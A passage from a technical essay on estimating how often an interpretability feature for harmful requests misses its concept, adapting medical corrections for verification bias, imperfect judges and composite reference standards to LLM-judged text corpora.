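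where odds are recall divided by one minus recall. When v₁ and v₀ are equal, the naive figure is right. Anthropic's corpus search therefore had no verification bias, because Claude rated snippets whether or not a feature fired on them. When v₁ is much larger, the naive figure mostly reflects how the researcher divided the reading, and the researcher could raise it simply by checking fewer silent texts.

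### Weighting each group by its size

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Write F = 1 if the feature fires on a text and F = 0 if it is silent, and C = 1 if the text contains the concept. By Bayes' theorem,

recall = P(F=1) P(C=1 | F=1) ÷ [P(F=1) P(C=1 | F=1) + P(F=0) P(C=1 | F=0)]

This is the earlier formula, precision × firing rate ÷ prevalence, with prevalence split into the texts the feature catches and those it misses. Begg and Greenes use the checked texts in each group to estimate how often the concept occurs in firing texts and in silent ones.

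In counts, let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of firing and silent texts in the corpus, n₁ and n₀ the numbers that the judge checks, and k₁ and k₀ the numbers of those that contain the concept. Then

recall ≈ N₁(k₁/n₁) ÷ [N₁(k₁/n₁) + N₀(k₀/n₀)]

Suppose the judge checks 200 firing snippets from the invented corpus and 1,000 silent ones.

| | In corpus | Checked | Contain the concept | Estimated total with the concept |
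|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 7,500 | 200 | 160 | 6,000 |
| Feature silent | 992,500 | 1,000 | 4 | 3,970 |

The naive recall is 160 ÷ 164, or 98%. The corrected recall is 6,000 ÷ 9,970, or about 60%, because each harmful request among the checked firing snippets represents 37.5 in the corpus, while each one among the checked silent snippets represents 992.5. The same weighting raises specificity from 96.1% to 99.85%.

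Corrections in medicine are often smaller, because missed cases are less outnumbered there. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* corrects the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

The corrected recall estimate of 60% is still very uncertain because it depends on four misses in 1,000 silent snippets. The 95% interval for the miss rate among silent snippets is 0.11% to 1.02%, or about 1,100 to 10,100 misses in the corpus, so recall could be from about 37% to 85%. The 200 firing snippets add less than two percentage points of uncertainty in either direction, so checking more of them would hardly narrow this range.

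Cronin and Vickers show that a single patient can change the result substantially. In their scan example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% with five missed cancers found, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also found this problem in published work. One study of a swab test for cervical cancer found no missed cases among the 122 of 435 women who had the reference examination, and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The result was more stable in a heart-scan study with 32 missed cases, which reported 65% and would have reported 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

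### What the correction assumes

The correction works only if the checked texts in each group are typical of that group. In symbols, if V = 1 means that the judge checks a text,

P(V=1 | F, C) = P(V=1 | F)

Among texts where the feature fired, those that contain the concept should be as likely to be checked as those that don't, and the same should hold among texts where it didn't fire. Statisticians then call the unchecked verdicts "missing at random". The name is a little misleading, because the chance of being checked may depend on anything the researcher has recorded and takes into account, such as the feature's output, as long as it doesn't also depend on whether the text contains the concept.

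In medicine, it is usually doubtful that the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result. A doctor may order a biopsy despite a normal scan because the patient looks ill, and patients who look ill are more likely to have cancer. De Groot and colleagues point out that a study's own data cannot test the assumption about who gets checked, because the information that would reveal a violation is missing. Interpretability researchers can read any text in the corpus, so they can make the assumption hold by choosing silent texts with a random number generator.

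The correction fails if researchers check whatever silent texts are at hand, such as missed requests that users have reported. Suppose silent texts with a harmful request are twice as likely to be checked as other silent texts. The miss rate then appears to be about 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and the corrected recall is 43%. If they are half as likely to be checked, the corrected recall is 75%. A researcher who can't rule out such selection can at least report how the recall estimate changes with the assumed strength of the selection.

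The assumption can also fail after a proper random draw. If the judge is a language model that declines to rate some very harmful requests, and the researcher drops those texts, the rest are no longer a random sample. If nobody checks any silent texts, this method cannot estimate recall. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) notes the same problem for medical tests.

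### Searching where misses are likely

When the judge reads randomly chosen silent snippets, most are not misses. Reading more of the snippets that are likely to be misses would be more efficient, as long as the recall estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a quick screen picks out 20,000 of the 992,500 silent snippets, and these contain 3,600 of the 4,000 misses. The remaining 972,500 snippets contain the other 400. The judge reads 500 snippets from each part and finds 90 misses in the first and none in the second. Pooling these results gives 90 misses in 1,000 silent snippets, which scales up to about 89,000 misses and a recall of 6%. This estimate is wrong because it ignores the screen, which strongly affected which snippets the judge read.

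Stratified sampling avoids this by estimating the misses in each part separately:

misses ≈ Σ Nₕ(kₕ/nₕ)

Here Nₕ is the size of part h, nₕ is the number of its texts the judge reads, and kₕ is the number of misses among them. The estimate for the screened part is 20,000 × 90/500 = 3,600 misses, with a 95% margin of about ±670. To find 90 misses by random sampling, the judge would have to read about 22,000 silent texts instead of 500.

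Researchers can screen silent texts in several ways, the simplest of which is a keyword list. Tian and colleagues mention earlier work that used written descriptions of features to filter datasets for relevant passages, and work by Gao and colleagues that fitted short word patterns, with wildcards, to the texts on which a feature fires. Researchers can also compute embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and pick the silent texts closest to those on which the feature fires correctly. This will mostly find misses that resemble the texts the feature already detects.

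The feature's own activation just below the threshold can also serve as a screen. For an autoencoder latent with a threshold of zero, this is wᵢ · x + bᵢ, the value before ReLU. The screen should work well for misses caused by a strict cutoff, but perhaps not for absorption. In the simplified example above, the "starts with S" latent has a value of exactly zero both on "short" and on a word whose activation is unrelated to either feature, so the screen can't distinguish them.

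A researcher with several screens can group the silent texts by their combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the Begg and Greenes correction for three screening tests, where the chance of being checked depends on all three. Three yes-or-no screens produce eight groups of silent texts, some of which may be too small to sample well.

Importance sampling does without separate parts. Each text i gets its own probability πᵢ of being checked, which can rise smoothly with a score from the screen. Each text that turns out to contain the concept then counts 1/πᵢ times:

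recall ≈ Σ 1/πᵢ over checked firing texts with the concept ÷ Σ 1/πᵢ over all checked texts with the concept

This is inverse-probability weighting. If the probability of being checked depends only on whether the feature fires, it gives the same answer as the Begg and Greenes method. The main requirement is that every text has some chance of being checked, because no weight can make up for texts that have none.

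Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods by dividing the cases into parts and favouring likely errors within each part. They tested this on six datasets by estimating a classifier's overall error rate, a closely related task. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits where the classifier made about 1% errors, the squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gains were much smaller elsewhere. With 500 labels on a credit dataset, for example, the combined method was 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, the combined method beat random sampling, but importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because its scores matched the errors poorly. On a second digits dataset, importance sampling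 alone clearly beat the combined method.

A bad screen therefore makes the estimate less precise but not biased, provided the researcher knows the sampling probabilities. Multiple imputation needs more modelling. It fills in each missing verdict several times with plausible values predicted from the other data, then combines the results. De Groot and colleagues recommend it when many recorded variables affect who gets checked. But Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, found that it did worst when the disease was uncommon. In simulations with 200 patients, a prevalence of 10% and a true sensitivity of 90%, its sensitivity estimates were on average 10 percentage points too low, compared with about 6 points for inverse-probability weighting and the Begg and Greenes correction. These simulated studies had checked, on average,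 less than one missed case. With 1,000 patients, all the methods were close to the truth.

### What a screen leaves behind

The screen in the example contains 90% of the misses, but the researcher can't know that without checking the rest. The judge read 500 of the remaining 972,500 snippets and found no misses. There are 400 misses among those snippets, but a sample of 500 has an 81% chance of containing none of them. If a sample of n texts contains no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 500 texts the limit is 0.6%, so the remainder could hold up to about 5,800 misses.

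With 3,600 misses in the screened part, recall is 62.5% if the remainder has none and 39% if it has 5,800. The screen therefore removed most of the uncertainty about the misses it could find, but much remains about the others. If the judge had found one miss in the remainder, it would have counted as 1,945 misses and lowered the recall estimate from 62.5% to 52%.

So some of the readings should go to the remainder, even though the judge finds the misses in the screened part. If the true rates were known, the best split of 1,000 readings would be about 280 in the screened part and 720 in the remainder. The standard error of the estimated number of misses would then be about 870, compared with 950 for an even split and 1,990 for ignoring the screen. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro point out that one can't normally work out the best split, because it depends on rates that can only be estimated from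 labels. They give each part a share of the labels proportional to its size. Here, that would mean reading only 20 snippets from the screened part, and without importance sampling within the parts the standard error would still be about 1,820. A small pilot sample from each part, kept separate from the final sample, should allow a better split.

### How many silent texts to check

The number of misses found matters far more than the number of texts read. If the judge finds k misses in a random sample of silent texts, the relative error in the estimated number of misses is about 1/√k. A bit of calculus turns this into an approximate 95% margin for recall:

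margin ≈ 1.96 × R(1 − R) ÷ √k

R(1 − R) is at most a quarter, so about 25 misses are enough for a margin of at most 10 percentage points, and about 100 for a margin of at most 5. Dividing the number of misses by a guess at the miss rate gives the number of silent snippets to check. At a miss rate of 0.4%, that is about 6,200 snippets for 25 misses and about 25,000 for 100. The formula is only rough when k is very small. For the four misses in the example, it gives a margin of 24 points on each side, while the exact interval is about as wide but lopsided.

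Sampling from the whole corpus at random, without separating firing from silent texts, takes more reading. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a bound on the error in this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in recall is no more than

√[ln(2/δ) ÷ (2m)]

where m is the number of checked texts that contain the concept. For a 95% guarantee of an error below 10 points, m has to be about 185, which means reading 18,500 random snippets at a prevalence of 1%. The bound is cautious, since it holds whatever the recall is. The usual approximation for a recall of 60% requires about 92 such texts, or 9,200 snippets. Separating the two groups reduces this to about 5,500 silent snippets plus the 200 firing ones.

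A researcher who uses a screen also has to decide how many unseen misses to accept in the remainder. To rule out more than M misses among N texts, the judge has to read about 3N/M of them and find none. For example, ruling out more than 1,000 misses among the 972,500 remaining snippets takes about 2,900 readings. If the judge finds a miss in those readings, the upper limit on misses rises.

### A search through five million crash reports

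Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, applied this kind of design to Texas police reports to find out how many car crashes involved a pregnant person according to the officer's written account. A list of word patterns such as "pregnan" and "trimester" flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 accounts. They then ran Jev, a model that answers a fixed question about a text with a probability, on all the flagged accounts, and it confirmed 5,333. The word list corresponds to the feature, and the unflagged accounts are the silent texts.

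Jev also checked a random sample of 499,306 unflagged accounts, about one in ten, and classified 45 as mentioning a pregnant person in the crash. Human readers assessed 42 of these and confirmed 14. Scaling this up to the whole state gives about 148 missed accounts and a recall of 97.3% for the word list.

Rafe and Das also checked Jev itself. They had human readers review a sample of the flagged accounts, including many for which Jev's output was uncertain, and weighted each account by the inverse of its probability of selection. Jev's weighted sensitivity was 99.9%. This figure applies only to accounts that the word list had flagged, so it isn't the recall of the whole search.

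More than a third of the accounts that people read for the check still contained names or other identifying details. Rafe and Das kept these accounts and restricted who could read them. Deleting them would have been an easier way to protect privacy, but it would have biased the results, because longer accounts tend to contain both more identifying details and more about pregnancy. Rafe and Das also set aside 15 accounts that the readers couldn't settle, and checked that counting all of these in the least favourable way would hardly change Jev's sensitivity.

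The figure of 148 depends on Jev having detected every pregnancy in the unflagged sample. To test this, people read 1,446 of the unflagged accounts, concentrating on those that Jev had scored closest to positive. None described a pregnancy, although one remained unclear. There could still be up to about 133 further misses statewide among accounts that Jev scored above its minimum, which would lower recall to about 95%. Another 456,920 accounts had the minimum score. A random sample of practical size would reveal little about these, so Rafe and Das searched them for 27 more terms, such as "prenatal" and "midwife". They found two matches, neither of them a pregnancy. This search would also have missed any account that described a pregnancy in other words.

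Pregnancy is easy to find with a word list. The pattern "pregnan" alone matched 5,318 accounts, nearly as many as Jev confirmed. A feature for harmful requests or deception would probably leave more misses in the remainder, and they would be harder to find with extra keywords.

### Different judges for firing and silent texts

If researchers read the few firing texts themselves and leave the thousands of silent ones to a cheap language model, their estimate of recall can be biased even if both judges apply their own definitions perfectly. Medical researchers call this practice differential verification.

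De Groot and colleagues discuss a study that tested whether patients who could fully straighten their elbow could safely go without an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. The others were supposed to have a telephone interview after 7 to 10 days, and an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. A small fracture that heals by itself may show up on an X-ray but not in the interview. Against the study's protocol, 181 patients who passed the elbow test had an X-ray anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used them to estimate what would have happened if everyone had had one. Among patients who passed the test, the estimated share without a fracture was lower than the study had reported and below its target of 97%. This estimate assumes that the 181 were typical of the patients who passed.

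Suppose a broad definition of "harmful request" includes novelists' questions about poisons and a narrow one does not. Under the broad definition, the invented feature fires on 6,000 harmful requests and misses 4,000. Under the narrow one, say it fires on 5,000 and misses 2,000.

| Definition for firing texts | Definition for silent texts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 60% |
| Narrow | Narrow | 71% |
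| Broad | Narrow | 75% |
| Narrow | Broad | 56% |

One mixture falls above the range of the two consistent answers and the other falls below it. This fits *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, which reports that the direction of the bias can vary. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones leads to overestimates of both sensitivity and specificity. That would be true if the weaker test tended to miss the disease, but if it found too many cases among the negatives, it would lower the estimated sensitivity instead.

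Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found only three statistical methods in medicine for handling differential verification, compared with 48 for handling patients whose status remains unchecked. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference test.

Researchers who study features can usually avoid the problem by giving the same judge both kinds of text in shuffled order, without showing whether the feature fired. Rafe and Das similarly hid Jev's probabilities from the human readers. If the better judge is too expensive to use on all the silent texts, it can check random samples of those the cheaper judge accepted and those it rejected. The rejected texts matter most, because there are far more of them and they may include misses that the cheaper judge did not recognise.

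## Correcting for one imperfect judge

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Real judges do make them, and when a concept is rare, even a very accurate judge can make a feature's recall look far lower than it is.

Suppose a language model judges every snippet in the invented corpus. It accepts 95% of the harmful requests (its recall) and rejects 99% of the harmless snippets (its specificity). Suppose also that its errors are conditionally independent of the feature's, so that among harmful snippets, and likewise among harmless ones, the judge errs equally often whether or not the feature fires.

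| | Harmful, accepted | Harmless, accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 5,700 | 15 | 5,715 |
| Feature silent | 3,800 | 9,885 | 13,685 |
| Total | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |

A researcher who treats the judge's verdicts as the truth will count 19,400 harmful requests, find that the feature fires on 5,715 of them, and report a recall of 29% instead of 60%. The judge labels only 1% of the harmless snippets as harmful, but there are 990,000 harmless snippets, so about half of the snippets it labels as harmful are harmless. The feature is correctly inactive on nearly all of these, but the researcher counts them as misses.

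The feature's measured precision drops only slightly, from 80% to 76% (5,715 of 7,500), so a researcher who tests the judge only on firing snippets will see little wrong with it.

### How the error depends on prevalence

Let R be the feature's recall and g the share of concept-free texts on which it fires. Let q be the judge's recall, e its false-positive rate (one minus its specificity) and θ the prevalence of the concept. Under conditional independence,

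apparent recall = [θRq + (1 − θ)ge] ÷ [θq + (1 − θ)e]

The denominator is the share of texts that the judge accepts, and the numerator is the share that it accepts and on which the feature also fires. If w is the judge's precision, this simplifies to

apparent recall = wR + (1 − w)g

In the example, w is 49% and g is only 0.15%, so the apparent recall is about half the true recall. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives the same result for medical tests and concludes that, under conditional independence, an imperfect reference makes a useful test look less sensitive than it is unless the reference has perfect specificity.

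The judge's recall matters much less. A judge that missed half of the harmful requests but never accepted a harmless snippet would still give an estimate of 60%, because the requests it accepted would be a representative sample of all the harmful requests. This depends on the independence assumption. If the judge misses the same requests as the feature, the estimate of the feature's recall can be too high.

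True recall does not depend on how common the concept is, as long as the mix of texts that contain it stays the same. Apparent recall does, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* points out. With the same feature and judge, it falls steeply as the concept becomes rarer:

| Prevalence | Share of accepted texts that are false positives | Apparent recall (true recall 60%) |
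|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 59% |
| 10% | 9% | 55% |
| 1% | 51% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 5% |

A judge that does well on a balanced test set can therefore be useless on ordinary text. At 1% prevalence, its specificity would have to be about 99.9% for the apparent recall to reach 54%, and 99.99% for it to reach 59%.

Content moderators have the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a set level.

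### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. If a judge accepts a share p of some set of texts, then

p = θq + (1 − θ)e

Solving for θ gives the true share that contains the concept:

θ = (p − e) ÷ (q − e)

The numerator removes the false positives, and the denominator scales up the rest to allow for texts that the judge missed.

To count a feature's misses, we apply this correction to the silent snippets alone. The judge accepts 13,685 of the 992,500 silent snippets, or 1.379%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 0.94 gives 0.403%, or 4,000 misses. The same calculation on the firing snippets gives 6,000 harmful requests, so the corrected recall is 60%. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives an equivalent formula in numbers of patients. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy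 studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three older medical methods for this situation, in which researchers know the reference's error rates and assume conditional independence.

Because both groups have the same denominator, q − e, it cancels out of the recall:

recall = (A₁ − eN₁) ÷ (A − eN)

Here N₁ is the number of firing texts and N is the number of all texts. The judge accepts A₁ of the firing texts and A of all texts. In the example, the formula gives (5,715 − 75) ÷ (19,400 − 10,000) = 0.60. The judge's recall does not appear in the formula, so researchers don't need to know it, provided it is the same on firing and silent texts. However, they need to know the false-positive rate very precisely. The next table shows the result of assuming a specificity of 99% when the true value is slightly different.

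| True specificity | Estimated misses (true number 4,000) | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | 6,100 | 50% |
| 99.0% | 4,000 | 60% |
| 99.2% | 1,900 | 76% |
| 99.4% | below zero | over 100% |

The correction subtracts 9,925 expected false positives from the 13,685 accepted silent snippets, so a small relative error in the false-positive count causes a large relative error in the remainder. Changing the specificity by 0.1 percentage points changes the estimate by about 1,050 misses.

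In the last row, the correction subtracts more false positives than there are accepted snippets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the estimator to correct a language model's judgements of similarity, sets such negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable, but doing the same for a feature would give a reported recall of 100%, which a reader could easily mistake for a success.

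A judge that accepts too little can leave the estimator with nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with low recall that flagged nothing in one batch of an agent's conversations. The paper concludes that only independent human data could show how common the problems were.

### Measuring the judge's own errors

Researchers estimate a judge's error rates from a calibration set, a collection of texts that both people and the judge have labelled. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the set had 164 pairs of items. GPT-5.4 accepted 61 of the 70 pairs that were similar and rejected 91 of the 94 that were not, which gives a recall of 87% and a specificity of 97%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%. To include this uncertainty in the final interval, the study resampled its data 10,000 times, each time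 drawing a new recall and specificity from the range consistent with the calibration set and applying the correction.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula instead, which they adapt from veterinary research. If the judge has seen n texts, and the calibration set has m₁ texts with the concept and m₀ without it, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

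[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² e(1 − e)/m₀ + θ² q(1 − q)/m₁] ÷ (q − e)²

The first term is the sampling error in the judge's acceptance rate, which becomes negligible when the judge rates a very large corpus. The other two terms come from the calibration set and don't shrink as the judge rates more texts. For a rare concept, the second term is by far the largest.

A calibration set with 1,000 harmless snippets would produce about 10 false positives on average. With 10 false positives, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected recall could be anywhere from 39% to 100%. With 10,000 harmless snippets and 100 false positives, the range for the corrected recall narrows to about 50% to 78%.

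Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide the human labels between harmful and harmless text. For the silent snippets, the best ratio is about 32 harmless snippets for every harmful one. An evenly balanced calibration set would waste nearly half of the labels.

The simulations used a much worse judge, with 90% recall and 70% specificity, along with 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration labels. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives happened to cancel. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models. Neither test involved a concept nearly as rare as misses among silent texts.

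### Whether to correct the judge at all

People who label 10,000 random silent snippets to calibrate a judge will find about 40 misses, and they could estimate recall directly from these without the judge. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of human labels and find that correcting the judge works better than estimating directly only if the judge is accurate enough for the task. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was, although one was on an easier benchmark. For the silent snippets in the example, the judge's specificity would have to be above roughly 99.7%, so that its false-positive rate is lower than the rate of misses it is supposed to measure.

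*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI starts from the judge's acceptance rate and subtracts the judge's average overcount in the human-labelled sample. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect, and that PPI++ is at least as good as any other standard method for yes-or-no verdicts.

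For such verdicts, the best method amounts to Begg and Greenes weighting, with the judge in place of the feature and people labelling a random sample of texts. This doesn't require the judge's error rates.

The variance formulas give the following results for the 4,000 misses in the example, if people label 10,000 silent snippets.

| Method | Standard error (misses) | Approximate 95% margin for recall |
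|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,100 | ±12 points |
| PPI | 1,000 | ±12 points |
| Human labels alone | 630 | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | 540 | ±6 points |
| Weighting, with 3,000 labels from accepted snippets and 7,000 from rejected ones | 200 | ±2 points |

The judge is therefore much more useful for choosing what people read than for making measurements to correct afterwards. The last row is somewhat optimistic because it relies on the 7,000 rejected snippets, which would contain only one or two misses, each representing about 140 misses in the corpus.

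On real votes from Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues found that 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++. Lee and colleagues' intervals on data from the same site were only 18 to 27 points wide, even at the 95% level. Much of the difference is probably because Chen and colleagues used small calibration sets, with 40 to 50 labels each, and judges that did little better than chance in some comparisons. Their simulations stop at a prevalence of 10%.

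The two teams prefer different methods because they assume different calibration sets. Chen and colleagues assume a random sample of the texts under study. Lee and colleagues allow the concept to be more or less common in the calibration set than in the corpus, and show that PPI is then biased while Rogan–Gladen is not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this advantage by comparing Rogan–Gladen with its own method, which calibrates the judge's scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. That method usually needs fewer labels, but it was off by up to 14 points when the share of positives changed, while the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below one point. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits someone who has an old calibration set, perhaps one with many harmful requests added, and can't label more. Interpretability researchers can usually draw a random sample from their own corpus, which leaves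 them little reason to use Rogan–Gladen.

### Judges that err more on some texts

Reusing an old calibration set also requires the judge to have the same recall and false-positive rate on the new texts, but these rates often differ. If the harmless snippets in the calibration set are mostly recipes and weather reports, the judge may make no errors on them. The correction then subtracts nothing, and the estimated recall stays at 29%. If the harmless snippets are mostly crime fiction, the judge may accept 5% of them, and the correction would subtract about 50,000 false positives from 19,400 accepted snippets.

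Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error. If the judge's actual rates on the new texts are q* and e*, the corrected share is off by

[θ(q* − q) + (1 − θ)(e* − e)] ÷ (q − e)

For a rare concept, 1 − θ is close to one, so a change in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by nearly the same amount. If the true false-positive rate is 0.8% rather than 1%, the estimated share of misses falls by 0.21 percentage points, which is the drop from 4,000 to 1,900 misses in the earlier table.

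Their main evidence that judges behave this way comes from an earlier analysis of web agents, which they cite but did not rerun. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In their own simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's results with the same two error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's records instead, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points.

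*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in real software. Three language models judged whether code patches from 35 agents fixed the reported bugs, and the projects' own tests provided the reference. The judges saw only the bug report and the patch, but they were more likely to accept a failed patch when it came from a more capable agent. Correcting the results for a new version of an agent with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A judge's error rates can therefore differ between two groups of text even when the judge doesn't know which group a text belongs to, so hiding whether the feature fired does not guarantee equal error rates on firing and silent texts.

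*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the correction reversed a comparison between two models. On biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. When both models shared a calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen estimator put the more accurate model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. Separate calibration sets avoided this confident error but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference about threefold.

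Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index, which is recall plus specificity minus one (q − e in the formulas above), and checking whether it differs between the groups. In the biology case it was only 0.09 and 0.18 for the first model's answers, a clear warning. But this check is too weak for rare concepts. The judge in the running example has an excellent index of 0.94, yet its errors still halve the apparent recall, and a change in specificity from 99% to 99.2% would barely alter the index. The ratio of the false-positive rate to the share of texts the judge accepts is more useful. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once this ratio exceeds about a tenth. For the silent snippets in the example, it is nearly three quarters.

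Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long texts, or for different topics, but this quickly uses up the labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 such groups and found that even with 4,800 calibration labels, about a fifth of the texts fell into groups with too few labels for a reliable estimate. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help either, because it makes the judge more consistent even on texts it usually gets wrong.

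Dobi and colleagues draw their human-checked items with the same sampling method as the items they measure, which is safer. For a feature, that means a random sample of silent texts from the same corpus, cut to the same length and judged with the same prompt. The rates being combined should also use the same unit. *Catching One in Five* warns that its own illustrative correction combines a recall measured per type of problem with a flag rate measured per conversation turn, so it shows only the rough size of the undercount.

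### Keeping only the clearest texts

A common way to avoid false positives is to count only texts that the judge rates as very clear examples. Anthropic's corpus search did this by keeping only snippets with a relevance score of 9 or 10. This lowers the judge's recall, but the apparent-recall formula suggests that the loss doesn't hurt the estimate of the feature's recall, while the gain in specificity improves it a lot.

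A stricter cutoff probably does raise specificity. Dobi and colleagues report that the items their language model wrongly flags are rarely clearly harmless and usually borderline under the policy. A stricter cutoff would remove many of these false positives, but it would also remove real violations that are borderline.

These are also the cases that a feature is likely to miss. In the earlier example, the feature fires on 95% of the 6,000 blunt requests but 7.5% of the 4,000 indirect ones. Suppose a strict judge accepts 90% of the blunt requests, 30% of the indirect ones and 0.02% of the harmless snippets. It accepts 6,600 harmful requests and about 200 harmless snippets, and the feature fires on 5,220 of these. The apparent recall is 77%, above the true 60%, whereas the more lenient judge gave 29%. Some cutoff in between would happen to give 60%, but nobody could identify it without already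 knowing the true recall.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator makes this worse. Removing the 200 false positives raises the estimate to 79%. The remaining error arises because the estimator assumes that the judge's recall is the same on the harmful requests that the feature catches and on those it misses, when it is 87% on the first group and about 35% on the second.

Researchers who use a strict cutoff should therefore describe the result as recall on clear cases, which is legitimate to report but differs from recall on all cases. A company that screens for harmful requests needs recall on all of them. Researchers can estimate this with stratified sampling, by dividing the texts into bands by the judge's score and having people label a random sample from each band. They have to include the lowest bands, because otherwise they can't estimate how many harmful requests the judge did not recognise.

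## Combining several detectors into one reference

When no single test is accurate enough to serve as the reference, medical researchers often combine several into a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that turns their results into one verdict. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from a study of a rapid test for the infection trichomoniasis. The usual reference was to grow the parasite in culture, but the study's researchers thought this missed some cases, so they counted a patient as infected if either culture or microscopy was positive.

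That is an "any positive" rule. An "all positive" rule counts a patient as infected only if every test is positive, and a k-of-n rule requires at least k positive results out of n. For example, one of the chlamydia and gonorrhoea studies in *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* required two of four assays to be positive.

To evaluate a feature this way, researchers choose the component detectors and a rule for combining them, apply them to every text, and score the feature against the combined verdicts as if they were the truth. They should fix the rule in advance so that they can't pick the one that gives the feature the best score. Naaktgeboren and colleagues give an example with 100 patients, based on the trichomoniasis study, in which the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98% under the "any" rule, but 96% and 80% under the "all"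 rule.

### The "any" and "all" rules

Suppose two components have recalls q₁ and q₂ and false-positive rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors are conditionally independent. The "any" rule misses a text only if both components miss it, and correctly rejects a text only if both reject it:

recall = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

specificity = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

The "all" rule accepts a text only if both components accept it:

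recall = q₁q₂

specificity = 1 − e₁e₂

In the running example, the judge has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%. We add a keyword rule with a recall of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%. If the feature's errors are also independent of those of the judge and the keyword rule, the million snippets divide as follows.

| Judge | Keyword rule | Harmful | Harmless | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
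| Accepts | Accepts | 6,650 | 50 | 3,990 |
| Accepts | Rejects | 2,850 | 9,850 | 1,725 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 350 | 4,900 | 217 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 150 | 975,200 | 1,568 |

The "any" rule counts the first three rows as harmful. These rows contain 24,650 snippets, and the feature fires on 5,932 of them, so its apparent recall is 24%. This estimate is worse than the 29% from the judge alone. The "all" rule counts only the first row as harmful. The feature fires on 3,990 of that row's 6,700 snippets, which gives an apparent recall of about 60%, the true value.

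The "any" rule finds 98.5% of the harmful requests but does badly because it also accepts 14,800 harmless snippets and counts nearly all of them as misses. The "all" rule rejects a third of the harmful requests, but its 99.995% specificity keeps out nearly all the harmless snippets. As with a single judge, specificity matters far more than recall when the concept is rare.

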